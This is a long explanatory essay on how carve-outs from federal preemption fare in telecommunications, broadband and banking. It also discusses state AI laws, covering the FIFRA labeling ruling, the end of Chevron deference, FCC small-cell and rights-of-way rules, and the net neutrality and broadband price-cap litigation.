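# How exemptions for state law fare after Congress or a president preempts: telecommunications, privacy, vehicles, banking and AI

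## How preemption works and what a carve-out does

Preemption occurs when U.S. federal law displaces state or local law. It comes from the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and requires state judges to follow it even when their own state's law conflicts with it. Federal statutes preempt at least some state law in banking, air transport, car safety, drugs, medical devices and many other fields.

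Such statutes usually leave some state law in force. A carve-out is any provision that exempts a class of state laws from preemption. Some carve-outs are savings clauses, which preserve certain state laws or remedies; others are exceptions, or waivers that an agency grants. Over the years, agencies and courts may narrow a carve-out by protecting fewer state laws than its words suggest, or broaden it by protecting more.

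### How federal law displaces state law

The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) distinguishes express preemption, which a federal statute states, from conflict and field preemption, which courts infer. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, expressly forbids states to enact laws "related to a price, route, or service of an air carrier". Courts find conflict preemption when nobody can obey both the federal and the state law, or when the state law obstructs a federal purpose. For instance, federal law requires a generic drug's label to copy the brand-name label, so state law cannot require the generic's maker to add a warning of its own. Courts find field preemption when federal regulation is so pervasive, or a federal interest so dominant, that Congress must have left the states no room, as with nuclear safety.

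A state law that a carve-out exempts from an express preemption clause can still fall to conflict preemption, as the Supreme Court held in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a case about car safety. One ground for conflict preemption is that a company cannot obey both state and federal law, and the Court has interpreted this ground broadly. According to the Congressional Research Service, it has found it "impossible" to obey both laws even where a company could have asked the federal government for permission to follow the state rule, or could have stopped selling the product.

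Small differences in the wording of an express preemption clause can greatly change how much state law it displaces. "Related to" is broad, and the Supreme Court relied on it to strike down state guidelines on how airlines advertise fares. "Covering", the word in the federal railroad safety statute, is narrower. In a 1993 case about a collision at a railroad crossing, federal speed limits displaced the claim that the train had gone too fast, but the claim about inadequate warning devices survived because the federal rules did not "substantially subsume" that subject. A qualifying phrase can also narrow a broad clause. The trucking statute copies the airline clause but adds "with respect to the transportation of property", and the Court relied on those words when it let a car owner sue a towing company over the storage and disposal of a towed car.

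Whether a state may go beyond a federal standard depends on whether that standard is a floor or a ceiling. Michael Herz of Cardozo School of Law, in The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026), gives the example of a federal rule that requires two months of training for inspectors and a California rule that requires four. Anyone who meets the California rule meets both. California may keep its rule if the federal standard is a floor, but if it is a ceiling, the California rule is preempted because the extra two months are a burden that federal policymakers chose not to impose.

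### Five kinds of carve-out

Carve-outs differ in what they protect, and each kind has its own weak point.

Some carve-outs protect a subject, such as local zoning. The federal pesticide statute, the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA), leaves states free to regulate the sale and use of pesticides but forbids them to add to the federal rules on labels. The protected subject is broad enough that a state could ban a pesticide outright, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026). Lawsuits over this kind of carve-out are mostly about whether a given law falls within the protected subject.

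Other carve-outs protect a type of law, whatever its subject. They usually protect tort law, under which people sue for damages over a private wrong, or generally applicable law, which governs everyone's conduct and does not single out one technology or industry. Negligence and consumer fraud law are examples of the latter. Many statutes are hard to classify because they are written in general terms but mainly affect one technology or industry. In *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, a paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Iskandar Haykel (2025) tested enacted state laws against a moratorium on state AI regulation, proposed by the House of Representatives, that excepted generally applicable laws. A 2021 Maine law restricts public officials' use of facial recognition. A court could exempt it as a law about facial recognition of every sort, or strike it down because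 facial recognition now largely is AI.

A carve-out can instead depend on how the state law compares with the federal one, exempting state laws that are "more stringent" than the federal law or "not inconsistent" with it. Herz cites the Clean Air Act, which lets states regulate stationary sources of pollution more strictly than the federal government does, but not less strictly. "More stringent" works well when both governments measure the same thing in the same units. "Not inconsistent" gives a court much more to decide, since a state rule that goes further than the federal one either supplements or contradicts it, depending on what Congress wanted.

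A fourth kind of carve-out preserves someone's ability to enforce the law. Federal law may displace a state's regulators but still leave its courts open to private suits, or its attorney general free to sue. National banks are the standard example. States may not supervise them, but a state attorney general can sue them under the state laws that still apply to them. The value of this kind of carve-out depends on how much law is left to enforce.

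Finally, Congress can preempt state law but let a federal agency grant exceptions. The Clean Air Act restricts state rules on emissions from new motor vehicles unless the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) grants a waiver. *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*, by lawyers at Baker Botts, cites this arrangement and airline deregulation as cases where Congress deliberately chose uniformity. Under the waiver system, a state's freedom to regulate depends on an agency whose leadership changes with the president.

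One statute may combine several of these, and a provision's label does little to determine its effect. The effect of a savings clause depends greatly on its specific wording (Duke Sanford School of Public Policy, 2022).

### Who decides how far a carve-out reaches

After Congress enacts a statute, the federal agency in charge of it usually acts first. The agency can take a position by rule (a binding regulation, usually issued after public comment), by order (a decision in a particular matter) or by guidance (a statement of its views that binds nobody outside the agency). A company that wants to escape the state law, or a state that wants to keep it, then goes to court, and the courts' interpretation is final unless Congress amends the statute.

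*Durnell* is a recent example of how much an agency's routine decisions can matter. John Durnell used the weedkiller Roundup for about twenty years, developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma and sued its maker, Monsanto, in Missouri for failing to warn of a cancer risk. A jury awarded him $1.25 million. FIFRA, the federal pesticide law, bars states from imposing labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones, and the EPA had repeatedly approved Roundup's label without a cancer warning. The parties disputed whether those approvals counted as federal requirements.

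Seven justices held that they did. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, reasoned that the statute gives preemptive force to requirements imposed "under" it, which include the agency's decisions as well as the statute's own provisions. EPA regulations require a manufacturer to use the approved label until the agency approves or requires a change. A state verdict that requires another warning therefore adds a requirement. The Court had reasoned the same way in 2008 about the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medical devices.

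Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Gorsuch, replied that FIFRA itself forbids the sale of a pesticide without adequate warnings and that Missouri law required the same thing. A state duty parallel to a federal one, she argued, is neither additional nor different. Under FIFRA, registration is only prima facie evidence of compliance, which later evidence can rebut. Jackson cited a Roundup label that the EPA approved in 1999 with no warning that the product could leak. The next year, the agency penalized Monsanto for selling a misbranded pesticide. In the majority's view, however, the provision on prima facie evidence governs the EPA's own enforcement and has no bearing on state tort suits.

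As a result, decisions about single products, and not only general regulations, can determine how much room the states have. Herz, in The Regulatory Review, warns against reading a broader theory of preemption into the case, since it depended on one provision of one statute and left other legal theories open to Roundup plaintiffs. That seems right, but the Court observed that several other federal statutes contain similar or identical labeling clauses. The Justice Department under President Biden thought that FIFRA did not preempt these claims, but by 2026 the federal government was arguing that it did.

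### The rules of interpretation

For decades the courts' rules for reading statutes favored the states. The main one is the presumption against preemption, which the Supreme Court stated in 1947. Under it, courts should not read a federal law to displace the states' historic police powers (their general power to govern for health, safety and welfare) unless that was "the clear and manifest purpose of Congress". This presumption could decide a close case. In *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005), which concerned the same FIFRA labeling clause as *Durnell*, the Court wrote that even if the company's reading were just as plausible as its own, it would have a duty to accept the reading that disfavors preemption.

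The Court never applied the presumption consistently, and in 2016 it appeared to abandon it for express clauses in *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust*. The justices held 5–2 that the federal Bankruptcy Code preempted a Puerto Rico law that let the territory's public utilities restructure their debts, according to SCOTUSblog's summary. Lower courts have since disagreed about how far the decision goes. The Congressional Research Service counted four federal appeals courts, the Fifth, Eighth, Ninth and Tenth Circuits, that no longer apply the presumption to express clauses, and one, the Third, that still does in areas that states have historically regulated.

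The Court could have settled the matter in *Durnell*, where the Missouri appeals court had started from the presumption. The American Free Enterprise Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business group that filed a brief supporting Monsanto, asked the justices to abandon the presumption. It counted five justices who had already called it incompatible with the Supremacy Clause, though one of them, Justice Scalia, died in 2016. The majority reversed the Missouri court without mentioning the presumption. This did not overrule it, and it may still help states where a court must infer preemption without an express clause, as it did in a 2009 case on drug labels. But a state that defends its law against an express clause can no longer count on winning when the clause is ambiguous.

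The other rule concerned deference, the weight a court gives to an agency's reading of a statute. Under the *Chevron* decision of 1984, courts had to accept an executive agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute, as King & Spalding's *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) recounts. Where *Chevron* applied, it favored whichever side the agency was on, whether or not that side was the states'. An agency could therefore narrow a vaguely worded carve-out if it opposed state law, or broaden it if it supported state law.

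The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* on June 28, 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Courts must exercise their own judgment about whether an agency has acted within its statutory authority, and may not defer to the agency merely because a statute is ambiguous (SCOTUSblog). The agency's view still deserves respect. The majority wrote that it can inform a court's judgment but cannot "supersede" it (Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, 2024).

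*Loper Bright* gives the states only limited help, because an agency needs no deference where Congress has plainly given it the power to act. Durnell's lawyers cited the decision to argue that the EPA's labeling procedures went beyond FIFRA. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the argument because FIFRA expressly authorizes the EPA to write regulations and to decide whether a label complies. Courts now give much less weight to an agency's opinion about what a carve-out means, but a requirement that the agency lawfully imposes can still displace state law.

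### Why an executive order cannot preempt state law

An agency's rule can preempt state law because Congress gave the agency authority to make it. Justice Thomas, who concurred in *Durnell*, doubts that even authorized agency action fits comfortably among the "Laws" that the Supremacy Clause makes supreme, since Congress did not pass it. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch, as lawyers at Steptoe put it, and cannot by itself preempt state legislation. A federal preference for a different policy does not displace state law either, as an essay in the Harvard Law Review points out in criticizing President Trump's December 2025 executive order on state AI laws. That order does not purport to preempt those laws, according to the Institute for Law & AI, a research organization.

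An order can direct officials to use powers they already have. This one led the Justice Department to set up a task force in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws in court. According to Baker Botts, a state law stops operating only after the Commerce Department identifies and refers it, the Justice Department sues, and a court grants an injunction. As the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, points out, the order gives federal agencies no new legal powers. The order itself is no ground for a suit, so the government must show that the state law violates the Constitution or an existing federal statute. Companies must keep obeying the state law until a court agrees.

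This matters for AI because states have passed AI laws and Congress has considered overriding them. By the Brennan Center's count, at least 40 states had enacted more than 149 key AI laws between 2019 and July 2025. Schmidt notes in *Trump’s Executive Order Signals Federal Disruption for New State AI Laws* that several major ones imposed new safety and accountability duties on developers from January 1, 2026. The proposals to preempt such laws include carve-outs. The House moratorium of 2025 would have exempted generally applicable laws and criminal penalties, and the December order calls for a federal statute that would spare state laws on child safety, among other subjects. The wording could decide which state laws survive. An Illinois law forbids employers to use AI in ways that discriminate against protected groups and requires them to tell employees when they use AI in employment decisions.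 Haykel judged that the moratorium would probably have voided it. A general ban on employment discrimination that does not mention AI would have had a much better chance of surviving.

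## Telecommunications: local control over cables and cell towers

Before 1996, most American towns had a single local telephone company, usually with a monopoly that the state protected. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened the business to competitors. But a new company still had to dig up streets or hang wires from poles, which required the city's permission. Congress therefore preempted state and local laws that keep companies out of the market, but exempted matters that states and cities had long controlled.

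The Act put these rules in two provisions of the older Communications Act. Section 253 covers telecommunications services in general, and section 332(c)(7) covers the zoning of cell towers and antennas. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and wireless service, has narrowed the exemptions in both since 2009, chiefly by deciding how long a delay or how high a fee amounts to a prohibition.

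### Section 253 and the missing subsection

Subsection (a) preempts state and local requirements that "prohibit or have the effect of prohibiting" a company's ability to provide telecommunications service. Most disputes are about whether a requirement has that effect. Every permit and fee makes service somewhat harder to provide, and the statute sets no threshold for when the added difficulty amounts to prohibition.

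Subsection (b) exempts state requirements that are "necessary to" preserve universal service (affordable service everywhere), protect public safety and welfare, maintain the quality of service and safeguard consumers' rights. These subjects are broad, but the requirements must also be competitively neutral. In 1997, the FCC preempted a Wyoming law that failed this condition because it shielded small rural telephone companies from competitors.

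Cities rely on the exemption in subsection (c). It preserves their authority to "manage the public rights-of-way", meaning streets, sidewalks and the space above and below them, and to require "fair and reasonable compensation" for their use. Cities must publish what they charge and treat competitors alike.

Courts disagreed about what compensation is fair, according to the FCC's *Build America* (2026), a proposal for new rules on wired networks. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit upheld a fee that Dearborn, Michigan, set as a share of a company's gross revenue. In 2006 the First Circuit struck down a five percent fee in Guayanilla, Puerto Rico, because it was unrelated to how much of the streets the company used. The Tenth Circuit rejected a Santa Fe ordinance that allowed an annual rent of $6,000 for one 12-by-18-foot block of concrete. None of the courts that struck down fees held that a city may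 recover only its costs.

Subsection (d) of *47 USC 253* directs the FCC to preempt a state or local requirement if it finds, after public comment, that the requirement violates "subsection (a) or (b)", but does not mention subsection (c).

Congress deliberately left (c) out of the enforcement clause. The Senate's 1995 bill would have let the FCC enforce the whole section. Senators Dianne Feinstein and Dirk Kempthorne, both former mayors, wanted to delete the clause because a small city would have to send lawyers to Washington to defend rules about its own streets. Senator Slade Gorton offered a compromise that kept the clause but took rights-of-way out of it. He explained that disputes about rights-of-way would go to the federal district court near the city. The Senate adopted his version.

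Cities conclude that the FCC has no power to preempt anything that falls within (c). The FCC replies that a city could then escape its jurisdiction by citing (c) as a defense, so the defendant's answer rather than the complaint would determine who hears the case. That is a real procedural problem, but it does not explain why Congress named (b), which is also a carve-out, and left out (c). The history supports the cities more than the FCC. The FCC's stronger argument is that it may at least interpret (a), and most of what it has done since 2009 has interpreted (a).

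### The zoning carve-out in section 332(c)(7)

Section 332(c)(7) carries the heading "Preservation of local zoning authority". Its subparagraph (A) provides that, except as the paragraph itself provides, nothing in the Communications Act limits local authority over where companies place, build and modify wireless facilities. Subparagraph (B) then lists the exceptions:

- A locality may not unreasonably discriminate among providers of equivalent services, or "prohibit or have the effect of prohibiting" wireless service.
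- It must act on an application "within a reasonable period of time".
- It must put a denial in writing and support it with substantial evidence.
- It may not regulate on the basis of the environmental effects of radio emissions if the facility meets the FCC's emission limits.
- A company that loses may sue within 30 days. If the dispute is about radio emissions, it may petition the FCC instead.

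The list mentions the FCC only in connection with radio emissions. Cities took this to mean that courts would decide everything else case by case, including what counts as a reasonable period of time.

### The 2009 deadlines and *City of Arlington*

In 2008 CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, asked the FCC to define a reasonable period for deciding applications. It reported about 3,300 pending applications, of which more than 760 had waited over a year. In 2009 the FCC set deadlines, which lawyers call shot clocks, of 90 days for applications to put an antenna on an existing structure and 150 days for other applications. If a city missed the deadline, the company could sue and the court would presume that the delay was unreasonable, though the city could rebut that presumption.

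Arlington and San Antonio, Texas, challenged the FCC's power to set any deadline. The FCC relied on its general authority to carry out the Communications Act. That authority lies outside section 332(c)(7), and under subparagraph (A) of that section, nothing outside the section limits local zoning. The Fifth Circuit found the statute ambiguous on this point and deferred to the FCC under *Chevron*.

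In *City of Arlington v. FCC* (2013), the Supreme Court considered only whether courts must defer to an agency about the extent of its own authority, and six justices held that they must. Justice Scalia wrote that no workable line separates questions about an agency's jurisdiction from other questions about how it applies its statute. Chief Justice Roberts argued in dissent that a court must first decide for itself whether Congress gave the agency power to interpret the provision at issue. The deadlines survived because the FCC's reading of the zoning carve-out was permissible, but the Court never decided whether that reading was correct.

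Congress itself had narrowed the exemption in 2012, when it required localities to approve changes to an existing tower that do not substantially alter its dimensions. The FCC later gave localities 60 days to approve such changes, after which an application counts as granted.

### The 2018 small cell order

Small cells are compact antennas that carriers mount close together on streetlights and utility poles to carry heavy data traffic. The reporter David Shepardson wrote in 2020 that FCC commissioners expected the country to need as many as 800,000 of them over a decade. A carrier could absorb a fee or a delay for one tower, but with small cells it would face that fee or delay at thousands of poles.

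In August 2018, the FCC declared that moratoria, meaning local freezes on applications or permits, violate section 253, even if a city never formally adopts one but delays indefinitely. The FCC issued its small cell order that September.

That 2018 order defined "the effect of prohibiting" to cover any local rule that "materially inhibits" a company's ability to compete in a fair and balanced legal and regulatory environment. The FCC had first used this test in a 1997 case about payphones, but some courts had since required proof of an actual or effective prohibition. Under the order, a carrier need only show that the rule materially hinders it from adding capacity or introducing a new service, not that it cannot serve the city at all. The FCC applied the same definition to section 332(c)(7), which uses the same words.

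It also shortened the deadlines to 60 days for a small cell on an existing structure and 90 days for one on a new structure. A city that misses a deadline is presumed both to have failed to act in time and to have prohibited service.

The order's most contested part limited fees to a reasonable approximation of the city's costs. The FCC argued that carriers have finite capital, so when a city charges more than its costs, they have less to spend on building elsewhere. It concluded that such fees, added up across the country, prohibit service even where no single fee does. To spare cities from having to calculate their costs, it presumed that a fee of up to $270 a year per small cell is lawful. A city may charge more if it can show that its costs are higher.

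Suppose a city had charged a carrier $1,000 a year for each of 100 small cells on the city's streetlights. Before the order, the city collected $100,000 a year, and a carrier that objected had to persuade a court that this particular fee prohibited service and was not fair compensation. After the order, the city can safely collect $27,000, or $270 per cell. It can collect $40,000 if it can document that inspection and administration cost it $400 a year per cell. The city must give up the other $60,000, which was rent, even if the carrier could easily have paid it and would have built the network anyway.

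The FCC's reasoning about capital also applies to fees that its order permits. A fee that exactly covers the city's costs still takes capital that a carrier could have spent elsewhere. The difference between this fee and a higher one is whether the city deserves the money, which is a question of "fair and reasonable compensation" under the carve-out in (c), not prohibition under (a).

### What the Ninth Circuit upheld and struck down

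Dozens of cities sued, and in *City of Portland v. United States* (2020) a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel upheld the FCC's ruling on moratoria, its "materially inhibits" test, its deadlines and, by two votes to one, its fee limits. The majority accepted that "fair and reasonable" compensation need not include a profit where the FCC had reasonably found that above-cost fees, taken together, prohibit service. Because cities still recover what they spend, it also rejected the claim that the limits take city property without just compensation.

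The court also rejected the cities' argument that they were acting as landlords rather than regulators when they rented out space on their own poles. It held that cities control access to the streets and the structures in them for public purposes, so section 253 applies to city-owned poles too.

Judge Bress dissented only on fees. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2020), he thought the FCC had not adequately explained why every fee above cost must have a prohibitive effect. A fee one dollar above cost, for example, might deter nobody. He did not say that high fees are lawful.

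The cities' main victory was on rules about appearance. The small cell order allowed aesthetic rules only if they were reasonable, no more burdensome than those for other infrastructure, objective, and published in advance. The court kept the reasonableness requirement and struck down the rest. Section 332(c)(7) forbids only *unreasonable* discrimination among *equivalent* services, so a city may treat a small cell differently from, say, a utility cabinet if it has a good reason. The court also found that the FCC had not adequately explained why aesthetic standards must be objective, given that judgments about appearance are seldom objective.

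### The carriers' case and the cities' reply

Carriers argue that a city can defeat the statute by not acting on applications. The telephone company TCG sought a franchise in White Plains, New York, and went more than seven years without getting one. Crown Castle, which builds fiber and wireless infrastructure, told the FCC that an underground fiber permit in Los Angeles takes nine months on average. T-Mobile described an Ohio city where 70 people in 13 departments review a single application.

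Carriers and their trade associations make a similar argument about fees. AT&T said in 2018 that Portland's fees were keeping it from installing small cells in the city, according to Shepardson. USTelecom, a trade association, reported that a Minnesota city asked for nearly $30,000 for one block. INCOMPAS (2026), which represents competing carriers, warned that such obstacles lead companies to abandon projects in the communities that most need them.

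Cities answer that the companies cause much of the delay. Minnesota local authorities told the FCC that Intrepid, a fiber company that had complained about them, took months to complete its own application properly. Arlington, Texas, receives 609 applications a year for work on wired networks, and companies abandon or never complete 146 of them. Digging near water mains and closing roads also require careful review. On fees, cities compare themselves to private landowners, who may charge market rates. Dallas warned that it might have to raise property taxes to replace lost fee revenue.

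Almost all of this evidence comes from the parties' own filings, and a collection of bad cases can't show how common they are. ACA Connects, a trade association of smaller cable and broadband companies that supports federal deadlines, told the FCC that most local agencies respond reasonably. Leawood, Kansas, processes complete applications within two business days. The evidence supports a remedy against slow cities more than a nationwide ban on rent. A city that charges rent has a reason to let carriers in, and the companies that abandoned projects blamed particular high fees, not every fee above cost.

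### The proceedings of 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 the FCC began to extend this approach with its wireless proposal, *Build America* (2025), which sought comment on reforms to free towers and other wireless infrastructure from "unlawful regulatory burdens". According to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Agenda Targets November to Finalize Wireless Siting Rules* (2026), the agency was considering shortening the deadlines for cities, extending them to large towers, and making approval automatic when a city misses one. The FCC's August 2026 agenda projected that final rules would take effect on November 2, but all such dates were open to revision.

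The wireline proposal, which covers fiber and other cables, is newer and in some ways more ambitious. In June 2026 the FCC proposed to presume that a city has prohibited service if it fails to act within 120 days on *all* the permits and agreements a project needs for a given right-of-way. The period would begin with the first application, even if it was incomplete. The FCC tentatively concluded that 120 days normally leaves enough time for the safety and street-management work that the carve-outs protect. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes National Standards for Wireline Access to Rights-of-Way* (2026), the adopted version also raises the possibility of applying the deadline outside the streets, such as to fiber huts and private utility easements. The carve-out in (c) mentions only public rights-of-way, so it might not help a city there.

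Fees for wireline projects would also have to reflect cost, and any in-kind payments would count toward the fee. If the presumptively lawful fee were $3,000 and the city required the company to install $1,200 of extra conduit for municipal use, the city could collect only $1,800 in cash unless it proved higher costs.

Comments on the proposal closed on September 21, 2026, and replies on November 5. Four days later, Neenan (2026) reported in *ISPs, Cities Still Miles Apart on Permitting* that the two sides had not moved. A bill in Congress, H.R. 2289 (U.S. Congress, 2026), would settle some of these questions by statute. It would replace section 332(c)(7) with a new version that keeps the old heading about preserving local zoning authority.

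Companies are also asking the FCC to preempt individual cities' rules. Trade groups backed several such petitions in 2026, including a challenge to permit rules in Maple Grove, Minnesota (Neenan, 2026, *Industry Backs ISP Challenge to Minnesota City Permit Rules*). One Minneapolis suburb told the FCC to reject a broadband company's petition because courts have held that broadband is not a "telecommunications service", the only kind of service that section 253 protects (Law360, *Bid For FCC Preemption 'Dead On Arrival,' Minn. City Says*). The FCC answers that fiber can usually carry telephone service too, and that section 253 protects the *ability* to provide it. The FCC has also asked about using section 253 against state AI laws.

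### After *Loper Bright*

*Loper Bright* ended *Chevron* deference but did not undo the FCC's earlier victories. The Supreme Court said it was not reopening decisions that relied on *Chevron*, so *City of Portland* remains binding in the Ninth Circuit. But *City of Arlington* no longer helps the FCC with new rules. In its 2026 proposal, the FCC accordingly asks repeatedly whether its interpretation is the "best reading" of section 253, not merely a reasonable one.

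The wireless deadlines are easier to defend. Section 332(c)(7) requires state and local governments to act within a "reasonable period of time", and *Loper Bright* gave "reasonable" as an example of a word Congress may use to leave an agency some discretion. Cities can still argue that Congress left the matter to the courts.

Section 253 contains no such phrase. Cities argue that if a ban on prohibiting service already implied a deadline, Congress would not have needed to add one in section 332(c)(7), which contains both. The FCC suggests in reply that its 120 days would mark the point at which delay amounts to prohibiting service, not how long a review should reasonably take. The distinction is coherent, but it requires evidence that projects typically fail after about four months, and the FCC was still asking companies for specific examples in June 2026.

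The wireline fee limit looks even weaker. The FCC acknowledged in 2018 that "fair and reasonable" can sometimes mean a market price, and a court could now adopt the cities' reading. Lower courts had already disagreed over whether the small cell order's reasoning covers wired networks. A federal court in Rochester, New York, applied it to wired networks in 2022, but the Tenth Circuit declined to do so in a 2023 case about fees in New Mexico.

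Even if the new rules survive, courts might not follow them. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court held that district courts need not follow the FCC's interpretation of a statute in a civil enforcement case. The FCC expects judges to treat its wireline standards as at least persuasive, and asks whether judges would be bound by them. It also acknowledges that section 253 does not expressly let it order a city to issue a permit, and it has not proposed automatic approval for wireline projects. A company might therefore get a city's slow procedure preempted but still not receive a permit to dig.

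## Broadband: an agency that preempts after giving up its own power to regulate

The FCC had less statutory support for preempting state broadband laws than it had in its disputes with cities, where it could cite provisions that restrict local rules. In 2018 it gave up most of its authority over internet providers and, in the same order, forbade the states to regulate in its place. Federal appeals courts have refused to enforce that ban. No carve-out protects state broadband laws, but they have survived because Congress gave the FCC no power to displace them.

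### The rule in *Louisiana Public Service Commission*

The principle comes from a dispute over how phone companies account for depreciation, the yearly loss in value of their equipment. Regulators let the companies charge customers for that loss. For a $1,000 switch, customers pay $100 a year if the regulator spreads the cost over ten years, or $50 a year over twenty. The FCC feared that states were letting companies recover their capital too slowly, so it ordered the states to use its depreciation methods when setting rates for in-state calls.

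The states relied on section 152(b) of the Communications Act, which provides that nothing in the Act gives the FCC jurisdiction over charges, practices or facilities "for or in connection with intrastate communication service". This exemption protects state authority over intrastate service by withholding power from the agency.

In *Louisiana Public Service Comm'n v. FCC* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court sided with the states 5–2, with two justices not taking part. The phone companies had argued that the states' accounting would frustrate the national goal of an efficient telephone network. The majority replied that an agency "literally has no power to act, let alone pre-empt" state law until Congress confers that power. It added that the best way to tell whether Congress wanted an agency's rules to displace state law is to look at the authority Congress gave the agency. An agency that could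 preempt whatever hindered its policy could override the limits in its own statute.

The companies also pointed out that the same wires and switches carried local and long-distance calls. The Court answered that the Act already had a procedure for dividing the cost of shared equipment, so a state could apply its own method to its share. It distinguished cases in which no such division was possible. When the FCC let customers attach their own telephones, for example, a state could not ban those phones for local calls without also keeping them off interstate calls.

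Internet service is hard to divide into intrastate and interstate parts, since one connection reaches websites in every state. Section 152(b) therefore does little for a state that wants to regulate broadband. States have relied instead on the broader rule that an agency cannot preempt state law on a subject it has no power to regulate.

### The 2018 order and *Mozilla v. FCC*

Net neutrality is the principle that an internet provider should treat all traffic alike. Net neutrality rules typically bar providers from blocking lawful websites, slowing them down ("throttling") or favoring companies that pay for faster delivery ("paid prioritization").

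Whether the FCC can impose net neutrality rules depends on how the Communications Act classifies broadband. If broadband is a "telecommunications service" under Title II, providers are common carriers, which may not charge unreasonable rates or discriminate unjustly. If it is an "information service" under Title I, the FCC cannot impose those duties. The FCC chose Title II in 2015 and adopted net neutrality rules. In 2018, under a new chairman, it moved broadband back to Title I and repealed them.

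The 2018 order also contained a Preemption Directive, which barred states from imposing any rule that the FCC had "repealed or decided to refrain from imposing", or any rule "more stringent" than the order itself. The digital-rights group EFF argued that the FCC was disclaiming authority over providers while still claiming the authority to stop states from filling the regulatory gap it had created.

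Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, other companies, advocacy groups and states challenged the order. In October 2019 the D.C. Circuit upheld the reclassification and most of the repeal. But it voted two to one to strike down the Preemption Directive because, according to the court's summary in the Benton Institute's *US Court of Appeals Issues Net Neutrality Decision* (2019), the FCC had not shown legal authority to issue it.

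The FCC could have pursued the same policy, with a statutory basis for restraining the states, by keeping broadband under Title II and declining to use most of its powers there. Title II lets the FCC "forbear" from applying a provision it considers unnecessary, and state regulators may not then apply that provision either. But the FCC had moved broadband to Title I, and the court held that it could not use Title II's forbearance power for a Title I service.

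Judge Stephen Williams dissented on this point. He reasoned that Congress had let the FCC choose between the two classifications, and that choosing the lighter one would achieve little if every state could restore the rules the FCC had removed.

The decision did not declare any state law valid. A Harvard Law Review comment, *Administrative Law Recent Case*, warned that it was too soon for supporters of state rules to celebrate, because providers could still challenge each rule as conflicting with the 2018 order.

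### California's net neutrality law

Providers did so in California. The state's 2018 law, SB-822, essentially copies the 2015 federal rules. It bars providers from blocking lawful content, degrading traffic because of its content, engaging in paid prioritization or unreasonably interfering with users' access to the internet, according to Jones Day's *Ninth Circuit Approves California's Net Neutrality Law, Shifts Focus to FCC* (2022). The law covers only service to customers in California.

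Trade associations asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the law during the lawsuit. The district court refused, and all three Ninth Circuit judges who heard the appeal agreed in *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022). Like the D.C. Circuit, they reasoned that by reclassifying broadband, the FCC had given up the authority it would need to preempt state law. The associations could not revive the Preemption Directive by presenting it as a conflict between state law and federal policy.

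The Congressional Research Service's *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022) notes that the ruling binds federal courts throughout the Ninth Circuit, including those in Washington and Oregon, which also have net neutrality laws.

### New York's price cap

New York went further and regulated prices. Its Affordable Broadband Act of 2021 requires providers to offer low-income households a plan for no more than $15 a month at 25 megabits per second, or $20 a month at 200 megabits per second. Households qualify if they receive certain public benefits. Providers may raise these prices every few years, and the state can exempt a company that serves 20,000 households or fewer if complying would be an unreasonable financial burden.

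A federal district court blocked the law in June 2021, before reaching a final judgment. It held that federal law occupies the whole field of interstate communications and that the price cap conflicted with the 2018 order. The Second Circuit rejected both theories by a 2–1 vote in *New York State Telecommunications Association, Inc. v. James* (2024).

On appeal, the providers narrowed the field they claimed was exclusively federal to the *rates* of interstate communications services, and argued that states had never regulated those. Judge Nathan, writing for the majority, replied that at least eleven states had laws or rules on cable television rates when cable was a lightly regulated Title I service, as broadband is now. Cable companies challenged Nevada's law as preempted but lost in 1968, and the Supreme Court affirmed the decision without a full opinion in 1970. Because of this history,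 the Second Circuit applied the presumption against preemption. The Communications Act gives the FCC jurisdiction over "all interstate and foreign communication", but the majority found nothing in the text that makes this jurisdiction exclusive.

New York had also argued that its law was purely intrastate because it covered only service to New Yorkers in New York. The court disagreed because, under its precedents, the test is whether the communications themselves cross state lines. The price cap therefore survived as a state regulation of an *interstate* service, outside the protection of section 152(b).

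The conflict theory failed for the reason given in *Mozilla*. The FCC cannot regulate the rates of a Title I service, so it cannot stop a state from regulating them. Stanford CIS (2024), an internet law center, notes that the court applied this principle to implied conflicts as well as express preemption. Otherwise a provider could get from a court the preemption that the FCC had no power to order.

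Judge Sullivan dissented. He thought the appeals court lacked jurisdiction because New York had agreed to a final judgment against itself so that it could appeal immediately. On the merits, he took the FCC's broad jurisdiction over interstate service as a sign that Congress meant to exclude the states. He also accepted the providers' comparison with the federal electricity and natural gas statutes, which use similar language and give a federal agency exclusive control of interstate wholesale sales.

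### Is a decision not to regulate a kind of rule?

Providers argue that a federal decision to leave a service unregulated deserves as much protection as a federal rule. If the FCC had adopted a mild rule on paid prioritization, a state could not have contradicted it, so it seems odd that a state gains more freedom when the FCC concludes that even a mild rule would do harm. A provider also can't easily run one network under fifty state policies.

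The Eighth Circuit has accepted this argument in two cases about telephone calls carried over the internet. The Federalist Society's *The Preemption Predicament Over Broadband Internet Access Services* cites the decisions, from 2007 and 2018, which held that state regulation of an information service "conflicts with the federal policy of nonregulation". A price cap in Minnesota, which is in the Eighth Circuit, would therefore face less favorable precedent than New York's did.

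In October 2019, the Supreme Court declined to review the later decision. Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Gorsuch, doubted that a policy of nonregulation is a "Law" with preemptive force under the Supremacy Clause. He later raised a similar doubt about agency action in *Durnell*.

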